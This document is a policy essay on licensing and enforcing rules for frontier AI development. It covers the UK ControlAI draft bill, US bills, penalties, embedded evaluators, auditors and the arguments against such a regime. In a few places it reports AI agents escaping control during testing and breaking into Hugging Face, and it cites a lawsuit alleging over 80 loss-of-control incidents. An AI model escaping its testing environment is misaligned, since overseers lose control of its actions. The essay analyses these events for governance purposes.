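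The FDA's first checkpoint for a new drug comes before the first human dose, because that is when the drug can first hurt someone. The equivalent checkpoint for AI would come before a large training run. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests phasing this in. Companies would first notify the government of planned runs, later submit a risk assessment or safety case, and eventually need approval for certain runs. *Certified Safe* (2024) also considers requiring approval for development as well as sale.

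Drug trials suggest how the gate could work. A company applying to train a model would register its tests in advance, so that it couldn't run ten and report only the most reassuring. The regulator might then approve the first tenth of the training run. In many large drug trials, an independent committee reviews interim results and can recommend stopping the trial. A similar committee could review the model's hacking scores at each checkpoint and pause the run if necessary.

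One approval at the start wouldn't be enough. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) points out that most regulation assumes models improve mainly through ever larger pretraining runs, and that this assumption has weakened. A model could pass every check during pretraining and then learn to hack during reinforcement learning. The company should therefore need separate permission for internal use and for later training likely to improve a precursor skill.

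An AI regulator with enough staff could probably make its final decision in weeks if it had followed the training run, because it would already have most of the evidence when the company applied to use the model. The FDA does something similar for some urgent drugs by reviewing parts of an application as the company finishes them. The obvious objection to approving AI models like drugs is that the review would take too long. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* notes that AI models often last only 10 to 15 months, about as long as a standard drug review.

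The regulator would still have little evidence for its first decision. Before a drug's first human trial, the FDA has animal results and a century of experience with how chemicals damage the liver and heart. An AI regulator would have results from smaller models, which may not show the skills that appear at larger scale. It could reasonably approve a modest increase in scale over a model it had already studied, and refuse a tenfold increase until the company had tested a model in between.

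## How would compliance be checked and breaches punished?

A licence or a ban restrains a developer only if somebody is likely to notice a breach and act on it. The UK draft bill would give government inspectors strong powers to look inside AI companies, backed by penalties of up to life in prison. In the United States, most outsiders who now check AI companies do so because the companies allow it.

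### Inspections and secret tests

Section 25 of ControlAI's draft creates "challenge inspections". The term comes from the Chemical Weapons Convention, which lets one country demand a short-notice inspection of a site in another. No country has ever used that power, probably because a mistaken accusation would be diplomatically embarrassing. The Home Secretary would risk less by inspecting a company in London.

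The Home Secretary could send an inspector, without suspecting anything, to a regulated chip supplier or to anyone with "monitoring obligations under section 13", which presumably means AI developers. But section 13 requires precautions and never mentions monitoring, so a developer could argue that it isn't subject to routine inspections. Any other inspection requires reasonable grounds to suspect that someone is developing superintelligence or pursuing automated AI research. Those grounds don't include operating a superintelligent system, so the draft gives the Home Secretary no clear power to inspect a company that runs a stolen one.

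Inspectors could enter business premises at any reasonable time, copy records, demand explanations and test any AI system. They wouldn't need a warrant, but they couldn't enter a private home. The police would deal with a researcher who trained models at home on rented chips.

Inspectors could also forbid the developer to watch or record their tests, or keep any details of them. The Home Secretary could publish only general conclusions. Keeping the tests secret would be difficult, because models usually run on the developer's servers, which record what users type. The inspectors would have to trust the developer to stop logging, or move the model to a government computer and protect it from theft there.

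Secret tests would also be hard to use as evidence in court, because defendants normally have a right to see the evidence against them, and an AI company would want to check a hacking test for mistakes. The tests would therefore be more useful for deciding whether to stop a project than for convicting anyone.

### Notices and emergency directions

The draft gives the Home Secretary three ways to intervene without going to court first.

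| Power | When the Home Secretary can use it | What it can require | Time limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suspension notice (section 26) | Reasonable belief in an actual or likely breach, and in a material risk of contributing to superintelligence | Stop an activity, or stop using particular systems or chips | None |
| Preservation notice (section 27) | Material may be relevant to an investigation or to other work under the Act | Keep data, records and systems unaltered | None |
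| Emergency direction (section 29) | Reasonable belief that a precursor skill has reached or is nearing a level that poses a material risk to national security | Stop or change an activity, restrict a system, or take other necessary steps | Six months, renewable |

The Home Secretary could issue an emergency direction even if a developer had followed every rule. If the developer's new model learned to hack into banks, for example, the Home Secretary could order the company to pause training and disconnect the model from the internet, after considering whether a milder step would be enough.

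Preservation notices matter because a company can delete a model or its logs in minutes. But a dangerous model can be stolen for as long as the company keeps it, so the notice should specify how securely the company must store it.

It's odd that suspension notices have no maximum length. Under an emergency direction, a company that has done nothing wrong gets a review after six months, while a company that is merely "likely" to break the law could face an open-ended suspension. The draft has no appeal procedure for either. A company could apply for judicial review, but judges would mostly consider whether the minister had acted lawfully and reasonably, not whether the model was dangerous. A specialist tribunal that could hear the case within days would be fairer, provided the order stayed in force in the meantime.

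Ignoring any of these orders carries up to two years in prison, a fine, or both. That seems light for refusing to switch off a model that threatens national security, given that the maximum sentence for intentionally pursuing automated AI research is life in prison.

### From a fine to a life sentence

| Offence in the UK draft | Maximum for a person | Maximum for a company |
|---|---|---|
| Developing, deploying or operating superintelligence | Life in prison | £18 million or 10% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater |
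| Pursuing automated AI research | Life in prison | The same |
| Ignoring the precautions in section 13 | A fine set by regulations | A fine set by regulations |
| Concealing information, obstructing an inspector or ignoring an order | Two years in prison, a fine, or both | An unlimited fine |

A company that keeps committing either of the first two offences can also face a daily fine of up to 5% of its average daily turnover. For a company with $50 billion in yearly turnover, that is about $6.8 million a day.

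The court must also order the forfeiture and destruction of anything relevant to the offence that the company used to build or run the system, though investigators can keep what they need from being destroyed. This includes model weights, data, code, hardware and computing infrastructure. A large data centre can cost tens of billions of dollars, so losing one could cost the company more than the fine. The draft doesn't protect a cloud provider that rented out its chips in good faith.

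Section 13 looks much milder, but section 8 connects it to the most serious offence. Suppose a company skips the required data screening to save a month, and its next model turns out to be far better at hacking. The case could develop like this:

1. Skipping the screening is an offence under section 13, and the punishment is a fine.
2. The model's hacking has materially improved, so section 8(2) presumes a substantial risk that the work could develop superintelligence or help someone else to.
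3. The company broke the rule at the time, and the breach is materially connected with that risk. Under section 8(3), this is enough to establish reckless disregard "in the absence of evidence to the contrary".
4. Reckless disregard of the risk is an offence under section 7, with a maximum sentence of life for the people responsible.

The prosecution might never have to show that anyone at the company was thinking about superintelligence.

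The defendant would have two good arguments. It could deny that the breach was connected with the risk, since the evidence that filtering prevents hacking is weak. It could also produce evidence that it had behaved reasonably, for example by taking other precautions. British courts usually read wording like section 8(3)'s to mean that a defendant need only raise some real evidence, and the prosecution must then prove its case beyond reasonable doubt.

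A company with a "reasonable excuse" for failing to take a precaution, such as a faulty filter from the Home Secretary's own approved list, commits no offence under section 13. But section 8(3) depends on non-compliance, whether or not it was an offence, so the company could still face the more serious charge. Its excuse would presumably count as evidence against that charge.

Section 20 contains a simpler mistake. It sets the fine for an offence under section 13(7), which requires the Home Secretary to review the precautionary assessment, but the offence is in section 13(9). Read literally, the draft sets no fine for ignoring the precautions.

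The link to recklessness would make companies take dull precautions seriously even if the fine were small. But life imprisonment is far harsher than a fine, and juries may hesitate to convict an engineer for skipping a filter. An offence of knowingly ignoring the precautions, with a maximum sentence of a few years in prison, would provide a penalty between the two.

### Which employees could go to prison?

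British safety law often makes directors liable if their company committed an offence with their consent or through their neglect. Section 22 of the draft goes much further and covers anyone "wholly or partly responsible" for another person's offence, and anyone who takes part in activities that contribute to one. An engineer who maintained the training software could face the same charge as the chief executive. The court must consider seniority, but only when sentencing.

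The engineer has a defence if they can show that they didn't intend to take part in anything that might be an offence, couldn't reasonably have known that they were doing so, and took all reasonable steps to avoid it. Someone who had doubts and kept working would probably fail the second test. This gives staff a reason to ask questions, but also a reason not to put their doubts in writing, whereas aviation's confidential reporting encourages staff to write theirs down.

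The whistleblowing scheme in section 24 would give worried employees anonymous channels to the police or a similar authority, make retaliation a crime, and give immunity to people who reported in good faith and had tried to prevent the breach. But the immunity is from prosecution "under this Part", meaning Part 4 of the Act, and the main offences are in Parts 2 and 3. A court might read the immunity generously, because Part 4 is what makes individual employees liable, but an employee deciding whether to report a crime that carries a life sentence shouldn't have to rely on that.

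The self-reporting scheme in section 23 also offers reduced liability to people who inform on somebody else before they come under investigation. Competition authorities use a similar method to break up cartels, which works because each member fears that another will confess first. Hundreds of people can know about a large training run, so the method might work well on AI companies too. But the first cartel member to confess can get full immunity, while the draft offers only a "reduction" and no reward. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10% to 30% of what it collects in large cases.

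### Dissolving the company

The US ban bill has fewer levels of punishment. According to the *Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act Release Summary* from the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders, individuals could get up to 20 years in prison, similar to the existing penalty for unlawfully developing nuclear weapons. Companies would face the "corporate death penalty", which MeriTalk explains as forcing a company to dissolve, cancelling its charter and permanently ending its business.

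Dissolution is a flawed deterrent, although it would get investors' attention. If every serious breach leads to dissolution, a company that has already committed one faces no further penalty for continuing. Prosecutors might also be reluctant to close a company whose models are used in hospitals and banks. And after a company is dissolved, its researchers can take what they know to a competitor. The UK draft's combination of large fines and the destruction of models is easier to adjust to the seriousness of the offence.

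The AI laws already passed in California, New York and the EU have much smaller penalties, and none of them includes prison. California's SB 53 allows penalties of up to $1 million per violation. New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027, allows $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. The EU can fine developers of general-purpose models up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is greater.

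### When does a fine deter?

A company that cares only about money will be deterred if:

chance of being caught and fined × size of the fine > gain from the breach

Suppose a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue could gain $500 million by skipping a safety step and releasing a model early. With a fine of $1 million, or 0.002% of revenue, the company would be $499 million better off even if it were certain to pay. A fine of 10% of revenue, or $5 billion, would deter the company if the chance of paying it exceeded 10%.

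| Law or bill | Largest fine for one violation | Chance of a fine needed to deter |
|---|---|---|
| SB 53, and a first violation of the RAISE Act | $1 million | Impossible, even at 100% |
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | $1.5 billion | More than 33% |
| UK draft bill, superintelligence offences | $5 billion | More than 10% |

Courts rarely impose these maximum fines. If a British court set the fine at a fifth of the limit, or $1 billion, the chance of being fined would have to exceed 50% for the expected fine to outweigh the gain. A prosecutor could also count many violations, but it would take 500 under SB 53 to cancel out the gain.

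Making the company hand over its profits adds little deterrence. If that were the only penalty, a company that got caught would end up where it started and one that didn't would keep the $500 million, so breaking the rule would always be worth trying. Combining it with the $5 billion fine lowers the chance of being caught needed to deter a violation from 10% to about 9%.

Under the UK draft, a lab with no turnover could be fined at most £18 million. Prison and the destruction of its models would have to be the main deterrents.

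The calculation leaves out reputation, and executives probably fear prison far more than a fine that shareholders pay. It also assumes the breach does limited harm. If a model escaped and caused a catastrophe, a fine would come too late, and the company couldn't pay for the damage. But the calculation does show how much deterrence depends on detection. OpenAI says it learned of its agents' attack only when Hugging Face told it, according to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*. If a developer skipped a data filter, there would be no victim to report it, so the chance of outsiders catching the breach could easily be below 10%.

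### Evaluators inside the companies

The best way to raise the chance of detecting a breach is to place independent evaluators inside the company. In October 2026 Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* that it had given six staff from METR access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

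OpenAI followed in November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which describes agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The last two study the inner workings of models. Each group works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for publication to be delayed.

Anthropic compares METR's staff to the examiners whom American regulators station inside large banks. METR's staff may well see as much as those examiners do, but the examiners work for the government, have a legal right to documents, and stay even if the bank objects to their findings. METR is at Anthropic by agreement, so Anthropic could presumably let the arrangement lapse.

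The agreed scopes of the assessments at OpenAI are a bigger limitation. An assessor studying how a model behaves in tests might have no right to examine whether the test network is secure, and the July break-in involved both. There are also very few assessors. METR now works inside both companies, so it could lose access to one if it wrote a harsh report about the other. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, so a rival partly owns one of OpenAI's assessors.

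The evaluators are still useful despite these problems. Even a fully independent inspector would learn very little without access, and METR could reconstruct the Hugging Face break-in only because it saw OpenAI's records. A law could preserve this access but put the regulator in control of it. The regulator would choose the evaluators, pay them from a levy on developers and receive their findings without redactions, and the developer could not remove them.

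### Auditors that companies hire

The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments that AI companies signed with President Trump on 29 September 2026, relies on auditors instead. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (December 2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors by 31 December. Minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so the companies have to choose their auditors before the standards are settled.

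Financial auditors have long depended on the companies they check. In 2000 Enron paid its auditor, Arthur Andersen, $25 million for auditing and $27 million for other work, and Andersen approved accounts that turned out to be badly misleading. After Enron collapsed, Congress created a board to inspect auditors of public companies and barred those auditors from selling many other services to the companies they audit. Boeing's in-house representatives had a similar conflict when they checked the 737 MAX. The accord would need comparable rules before its audits deserved much trust.

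Two proposals in Congress would regulate the auditors as well as the developers. One is the Great American AI Act, a discussion draft that Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan released in June. According to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill* (2026), it would have the federal Center for AI Standards and Innovation license "independent verification organizations" to audit developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Violations would cost $1 million each. NetChoice, a technology trade group, objected that audits could expose trade secrets. Public Citizen, a consumer group, worried instead that the bill would be "just words on paper" without federal staff to enforce it.

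In July the same two representatives introduced the main safety provisions as the FRONTIER Act, which sorts developers into three tiers. Any developer that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ operations would have to report on its models and any incidents. Developers with at least $50 million in revenue and $1 billion in recent AI spending would also need an independent audit every year. The largest, probably about five companies, would have to hire a licensed organisation to assess them continuously, and that organisation would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the government.

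The Secretary of Commerce could then suspend a model's development, release or internal use, at first for 45 days. Ignoring the order would carry a fine of up to $10 million a day. Even at the maximum fine, a company that expected to gain $500 million would still profit if it defied the order for less than 50 days. But wilful violations would also be crimes, so executives would have a personal reason to comply.

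The licences are an improvement on the accord, and the bill would have Congress's auditors report each year on whether the audit industry was still independent. But the new office couldn't demand documents or compel testimony, so if a company's auditor missed something, the government would have no means of its own to find it. The bill also leaves out the June draft's whistleblower protections, although an employee is often best placed to contradict an auditor.

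Anthropic has circulated a weaker proposal, which Politico published in October. *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (The Next Web, October 2026) reports that evaluators wouldn't need a licence, and that the government could block a model only after showing a court that it posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Without licences, a developer could choose a lenient evaluator. Requiring the government to go to court first protects companies from arbitrary decisions by a minister, but a fast-moving incident could be over before the hearing. The FRONTIER Act suits an emergency better because it lets the government act first and then requires it to justify itself quickly.

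### Enforcement so far

In February 2026, within weeks of SB 53 taking effect, a watchdog group made the first public accusation under the law, saying that OpenAI had broken it when it released GPT-5.3-Codex. OpenAI said it believed it was complying. Fortune (2026) reported that the state attorney general's office wouldn't confirm or deny an investigation. The office doesn't appear to have announced any penalty under SB 53 since. Such cases are hard to judge from outside because a company can interpret its safety framework in its own favour.

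State officials have relied more on older laws. A coalition of attorneys general was already investigating OpenAI in June, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Probed by Coalition of State Attorneys General* (2026). The Pennsylvania Attorney General's *Attorney General Sunday Joins Coalition Demanding Transparency From OpenAI* describes how 15 states demanded answers from the company after the Hugging Face break-in.

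On 16 November California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI. The complaint's caption cites the state's Unfair Competition Law and public nuisance law, but not SB 53. Bonta alleges that OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment, missed signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and misled the public about its safety. An OpenAI spokesperson replied that the lawsuit seemed to single the company out over a problem that every major lab had identified (Boone, 2026, *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*).

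The complaint also says that OpenAI admitted to investigators that it had lost control of agents during testing in more than 80 incidents, but had publicly disclosed only 27 (Xinhua, *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures*, 2026). If that's right, it is the strongest evidence so far that a regime needs the power to demand information and can't rely on what companies choose to publish.

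California is asking for $2,500 per violation from each of two OpenAI entities. If each of 80 incidents counted once, the total would be:

80 × $2,500 × 2 = $400,000

That would hardly affect OpenAI. But courts can count violations differently, such as by the number of misleading statements. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld penalties of about $302 million against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of roughly 240,000 violations. Bonta also wants OpenAI to give up any profits from the alleged practices, and he wants a court order requiring it to change how it works. The order could matter most, because breaking it would be contempt of court, but it could take years to get. The state had already taken four months to file the case.

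The EU's AI Office has had stronger powers since 2 August 2026. It can demand documents, test general-purpose models and ask for fixes, and the European Commission can restrict a model, order its recall or fine the developer. A fine in the first four months would have been surprising, since the Commission must first send the developer its preliminary findings and let it respond. Developers also have until August 2027 to bring models that were on the market before August 2025 into line with the AI Act.

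## What are the strongest arguments against such a regime?

Some critics think binding rules on precursors to superintelligence would be unlawful, useless or too expensive. Campaigners for a full halt think the rules would let dangerous work continue with official approval. Parliament or Congress could meet several of these objections by redrafting a clause or two, but not the objections about foreign developers.

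### Free speech in the United States

An American company could argue that the First Amendment protects AI models. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the amendment protects the source code of encryption programs, because programmers use code to exchange ideas. Publishing a model's weights looks similar to publishing source code, and the US ban bill would forbid even possessing some models. The ban on models that deceive people is especially open to this challenge, because a model deceives people mainly through what it writes. In 2012 the Supreme Court struck down a law against lying about military medals, so Congress can't ban statements just because they are false.

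The government's best answer is that it would be regulating what a model does. In 2001 another appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted the program's function and not any ideas it expressed. Model weights are similar, since people don't read them to learn the developer's opinions. A ban on models that break into networks would probably survive on this reasoning. A rule like the UK draft's data precaution would be more likely to be struck down in an American court, because it picks out documents by their content.

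Courts can block even laws that only require disclosure. In 2024 an appeals court blocked part of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined hate speech and disinformation. Safety frameworks are more factual than those reports, but a company could still argue that the state was forcing it to give opinions about catastrophic risk. Drafters can't find out in advance whether that argument would succeed, because federal courts only decide real disputes.

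### Delegation and the courts after 2024

Congress can let an agency fill in the details of a law if it supplies an "intelligible principle". The Supreme Court has struck down statutes for failing this test only in 1935, and in June 2025 it voted six to three to reject such a challenge to a telecoms fund. In 1991 it upheld a law that let the Attorney General temporarily ban new drugs, even though people who sold them could go to prison. Congress could probably let an AI department add new precursor capabilities to those it regulates in the same way.

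"Could lead to superintelligence" is a weak principle for a law, and a criminal law must also make clear what it forbids. In 2015 the U.S. Supreme Court struck down part of a sentencing law because judges couldn't tell which crimes it counted as violent. Legislators could address this problem by writing precise thresholds into the statute, but that is easy for compute and hard for an AI system's skills.

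Three Supreme Court decisions from 2024 would make an AI regulator's work slower:

- ***Loper Bright*:** this is the decision that ended judges' deference to agencies on ambiguous statutes. Congress can still expressly give an agency the power to define a term.
- ***SEC v. Jarkesy*:** a person whom the financial regulator accuses of fraud can insist on a jury before paying a fine. An AI department might also have to go to court for each fine.
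- ***Corner Post*:** the six-year limit for challenging a rule starts when the rule first harms the challenger. A start-up founded in 2035 could therefore attack a rule made in 2028.

None of these arguments would make the regime unlawful, but they strengthen the case for putting as much as possible in the statute itself, which then becomes harder to update.

### UK crimes that ministers define

British courts can't strike down an Act of Parliament, so the objection in Britain is mostly one of principle. In 2021 a House of Lords committee complained in *Democracy Denied?* about "skeleton bills", which leave the substance of the law to ministers. ControlAI's draft does this in part. Pursuing an accelerant carries a life sentence, but nobody can know what all the accelerants are until the Home Secretary specifies them.

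There is a precedent in drug law, where ministers can add a drug to the most serious class, and anyone who then supplies it risks a life sentence. But ministers must first consult an expert council, and both Houses must approve the change. The draft doesn't require the Home Secretary to consult anyone before adding a precursor, though Parliament could easily add a duty to consult the AI Security Institute.

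Legal certainty is a bigger problem. An improvement in a skill is "material" if a qualified evaluator would consider it meaningful, a less definite test than a chemist's identification of a banned drug. Article 7 of the European Convention on Human Rights requires that people can work out beforehand, with legal advice if necessary, what conduct is criminal. British judges tolerate a good deal of vagueness, and in 2005 the Law Lords held that the old crime of public nuisance met this requirement. If judges found the Act too vague, they could only declare it incompatible with the Convention, but they could quash regulations that were too vague.

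The Home Office could test this objection before any vote by giving twenty evaluators the same results for thirty pairs of models and asking which pairs show a material improvement. If the evaluators nearly always agreed, the objection would be much weaker. If they split on a third of the pairs, a developer could hardly be expected to know what counts as a material improvement.

### Would developers move abroad?

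Because the UK draft covers work done in Britain but not sales there, a developer could move its researchers to another country and keep its British customers. It would have to relocate staff but no factory, and it may already train its models on chips in other countries.

Stem cell research offers some evidence that a restriction can shift research between countries, but probably by less than its opponents fear. After President Bush restricted federal funding in 2001, one leading researcher, Roger Pedersen, left California for Cambridge. Jeffrey Furman, Fiona Murray and Scott Stern estimated in *Growing Stem Cells* (2012) that American output in the field fell 35% to 40% below its expected level. It then recovered, helped by collaboration with scientists abroad. The UK draft is far harsher than a funding rule because it threatens researchers with prison.

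American developers would find it harder to leave the country, because much of their computing power is in large data centres there. Britain has less to keep developers from leaving. If Google DeepMind moved its London researchers to California, Britain would lose the jobs and its best source of information about frontier AI, while the risk to the world would be about the same. Placing duties on anyone who sells a model in Britain, as EU law does for sales in the EU, would remove most of the reason to move, but those duties wouldn't apply to a company that kept its model private.

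### Rival states and open-weight models

The objection about rivals is more serious. Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese firms outside Britain's reach, according to the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026). The committee of MPs adds that Chinese developers increasingly publish their models' weights, which makes the models easy to adopt and hard to control. Kanishka Narayan, the British AI minister, said in a speech that openly distributed models "make it impossible to be an isolated island" (*Building a Safer, More Secure Britain in the age of AI*, 2026).

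Sebastian Raschka calculates in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026) that the best open-weight model, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, is about three months behind the best public closed models. Epoch AI puts the gap in hacking at six to seven months in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* (October 2026).

Suppose the US paused its leading developers and China did not. The time for Chinese open-weight models to catch up would be:

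catch-up time = current gap ÷ followers' speed as a share of the leaders' old speed

| Followers' speed during the pause | Catch-up in general ability | Catch-up in hacking |
|---|---|---|
| Same as the leaders' old speed | 3 months | 6.5 months |
| Half | 6 months | 13 months |
| A quarter | 12 months | 26 months |

Nobody knows which row is right. Followers might slow down a lot if the leaders stopped, because they learn from the leaders' published methods and train on their models' outputs. They also have fewer advanced chips. But American rules took four years on average in the 2009 review, and even in the slowest row, a pause that long would end with Chinese models well ahead of where the American ones had stopped.

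Supporters of a ban reply that nobody wins a race to build something uncontrollable. RUSI, a London defence think tank, published a commentary arguing that no state has an interest in anyone developing superintelligence. It proposes that Britain ban superintelligence first and then build a coalition of states to prohibit it globally. The argument is convincing for superintelligence if the premise about control is right, but much less convincing for precursors, because a model that hacks twice as well is useful to an intelligence service whether or not it is a step towards superintelligence.

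ControlAI makes a version of this objection itself in *Datacenter Bans or AI Deregulation?*, which calls a domestic ban on data centres "unilateral disarmament" and points out that precursors often have other uses. ControlAI still thinks countries should ban superintelligence without waiting for others. The UK draft is consistent with this argument on compute, which it would monitor but not limit. But it would also restrict hacking skill and ban automated AI research in Britain whatever other countries did, and ControlAI's argument about data centres seems to apply to those measures too.

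### What would the UK draft's international duties achieve?

Part 5 of the draft is meant to deal with foreign developers. Section 32 requires the Home Secretary to seek a worldwide agreement that bans superintelligence, restricts precursors, provides for inspections and puts pressure on countries that stay out. Section 33 requires a meeting of ministers in each half of the year. The first annual report must set out the government's negotiating aims, and the preparedness plans must cover a superintelligent system built abroad.

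These duties would make it harder for a government to neglect the subject and would give Parliament a standard to judge the government by. Sobel claims little more than this, conceding in the PoliticsHome article that the bill may not by itself produce an international agreement but saying it would "compel the government to reckon with the threats".

The Home Secretary would have to seek an international agreement but not secure one, and judges would be reluctant to rule on whether a minister had negotiated hard enough. The only governments the Home Secretary must engage with are Britain's "Five Eyes" intelligence partners, the US, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. China comes under "other states" that the Home Secretary considers appropriate, so a minister could comply for years without speaking to the country that publishes the strongest open-weight models. Even with a treaty, governments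 could not recall weights that people have already downloaded.

The argument about rivals depends largely on whether the United States and China would agree to limits that each could verify. If they would, early British rules could serve as a model, but without an agreement, restricting precursors would burden Britain and do little to make it safer.

### Compliance costs and large incumbents

Rules usually burden small companies more than large ones. If compliance takes 20 people at £150,000 each, it costs £3 million a year. That is 30% of the budget of a start-up spending £10 million a year, but less than 0.01% of the revenue of a company that takes in $50 billion.

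The EU's privacy law, the GDPR, shows how regulation can favor large companies. Garrett Johnson, Scott Shriver and Samuel Goldberg found in *Privacy and Market Concentration* that websites used 15% fewer outside technology suppliers soon after the law took effect in 2018, and that the market for those suppliers became 17% more concentrated. Websites were more likely to drop small suppliers than to drop Google. The effect faded over the following months.

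The GDPR covers nearly everyone who handles personal data, whereas California and New York exempt developers with less than $500 million in revenue from most of their AI rules. Even without those rules, a start-up can't easily challenge OpenAI, because a frontier training run can cost hundreds of millions of dollars. The objection that compliance costs favor large companies is stronger against the UK draft, which includes a promise of proportionality but no threshold. If regulators published what compliance cost companies of different sizes, outsiders could test the objection within a couple of years.

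The wider economic cost is harder to estimate. Using OECD estimates, the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee calculates that AI could make the British economy up to £400 billion larger after ten years. If the regime prevented a tenth of that gain, Britain would be losing up to £40 billion a year by then. But most of the gain would come from ordinary businesses using AI, and the draft would still let them use foreign models. The committee also thinks people won't adopt AI widely unless they trust it, in which case some regulation would help growth.

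### Could the industry capture its regulator?

The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries generally obtain the regulation they want, because each company has a lot at stake and each voter has very little. AI companies have already tried to shape the rules. OpenAI published its own blueprint for a federal framework in June, the same week its chief executive met congressional leaders (Khan, 2026, *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI*). In Britain, the prime minister told MPs that proposals for controlling AI drew partly on conversations with the leading labs (transcript in Byrne, 2026, *Today’s AI debate with Andy Burnham*).

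An AI regulator would be vulnerable to capture by the companies it oversees. Very few people understand frontier models, most of them work for those companies, and the regulator's staff could multiply their salaries by moving to one. The FAA's experience with Boeing shows that capture can happen even in an agency with decades of expertise. Consulting companies isn't itself capture, and a government that refused to do so would write worse rules.

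Without a regulator, though, the companies make every decision themselves. Even a partly captured regulator is probably better than voluntary promises if it has to publish its reasons and its staff can't join a developer for a year or two after leaving. One warning sign of capture would be that the regulator had never refused or delayed anything a large company wanted.

### Precursor skills that people need

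Hacking skill also protects people. In August 2025, automated systems in the final of a competition run by DARPA, an American military research agency, found 54 flaws that the organisers had planted in widely used software, as well as 18 real ones. The British government is working on Cyber Shield, a national programme of AI-enabled defence, according to *Artificial intelligence update* (Narayan, 2026).

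The hacking skill in the UK draft covers breaking into systems but not finding flaws in them, yet defenders often need a working attack to show that a flaw is serious and that a repair works. Parts 2 and 3 of the draft also bind the Crown, so they apply to the government, including the AI Security Institute. If the Institute's staff fine-tuned a model to test how well it could hack, they could be guilty of intentionally developing superintelligence, however good their purposes. Nobody would want to prosecute them, but the draft needs an exemption for authorised testing.

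Exemptions for approved defenders would answer part of the wider objection. A company could train a strong hacking model under supervision and give it to banks, hospitals and software makers first. That makes sense only while cooperative companies have the best models. Open-weight models are six to seven months behind in hacking, so defenders have about that long to fix the vulnerabilities that closed models find. If the law prevented closed models from improving, the first much stronger hacking model might be one that anyone could download.

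Attackers benefit from the same skill, and seem to have benefited a lot recently. Burnham told the committee of MPs that British organisations had reported more AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined. The most useful evidence would compare how long organisations take to install repairs with how long attackers take to exploit the same flaws. If repairs usually come first, restricting the skill does more harm than good.

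### The case for a full halt

Campaigners for a halt object that the public will take a licence to mean that a project is acceptable. Scher and colleagues start from the argument of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a 2025 book by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, that building superintelligence with anything like current methods would lead to human extinction. They add that even a 10% chance of extinction, which many experts consider about right, would demand a drastic response. No regulator would license an airliner with a 10% chance of killing its passengers. Scher and colleagues want an international agreement to postpone superintelligence until the world has solved the problem, which might take decades.

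Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, says in *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (2026) that governments should act now "instead of waiting for another warning shot". Juan Felipe Cerón Uribe, who works on safety at OpenAI, and Swante Scholz, an engineer at Google DeepMind, both endorsed the US ban bill. Scholz told Cappelletti that the most likely outcome of the current path is "an existential catastrophe for humanity".

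A partial measure can reduce pressure for a full ban or lead to one. The Partial Test Ban Treaty of 1963 stopped the US and the Soviet Union from testing nuclear weapons in the atmosphere. It calmed the public, and both countries then carried out more tests underground than they had carried out in total before the treaty. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 at first only halved production of the main chemicals that damage the ozone layer, but within five years governments had agreed to end it almost completely in rich countries. They went further because manufacturers had developed substitutes and scientists could measure the damage. Narrower AI systems could replace superintelligence for many purposes, but nobody can measure the danger of superintelligence as clearly.

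The objection that a regime would come too late is harder to answer. On 29 November the AI Security Institute wrote to Burnham that capabilities "could advance faster than the ability to oversee and control them", although this remained highly uncertain. If AI systems are doing most AI research by the end of 2027, a licensing body that opens in 2028 will be too late to influence the most important decisions.

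But a halt needs nearly everything a compliance regime needs. Officials would have to find the data centres, count the chips, test the models and punish cheats, and no country yet has a body that can do all of this. Supporters of a halt could reasonably back a regime that gave officials these powers, as long as the statute required work to stop when a model passed a stated limit. Without that limit, they would be right to suspect that the regulator would approve each model because it was only slightly more dangerous than the last.

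### Transparency, liability and private overseers

The mildest alternative is to require only disclosure. Dean Ball, a policy writer who has worked in the Trump White House, has drafted a statute built around published safety frameworks, with a threshold of 25 million monthly American users. Supporters of this approach think officials don't yet know enough to write good technical rules and would learn from disclosure with little burden. Several of the UK draft's precautions do rest on thin evidence, which supports their view. But a threshold based on users misses a lab that keeps its best model private, and disclosure works only if someone can act on it.

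Liability would make developers pay for the harm they cause, without requiring officials to decide in advance which methods are safe. The Joint Committee on Human Rights' *Human Rights and the Regulation of AI* (2026) found that the large technology companies that develop AI systems are far too free to pass liability on to those who deploy them, and argued that responsibility should rest with whoever can best prevent the harm. However, no company could pay for a catastrophe. As a partial solution, the American law professor Gabriel Weil proposed in *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that courts add punitive damages when a smaller accident shows that a developer risked a much larger one.

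Suppose a developer's work carries a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing $1 trillion of harm, and causes a smaller accident of the same kind every two years. The expected catastrophic harm is:

1/10,000 × $1 trillion = $100 million per year

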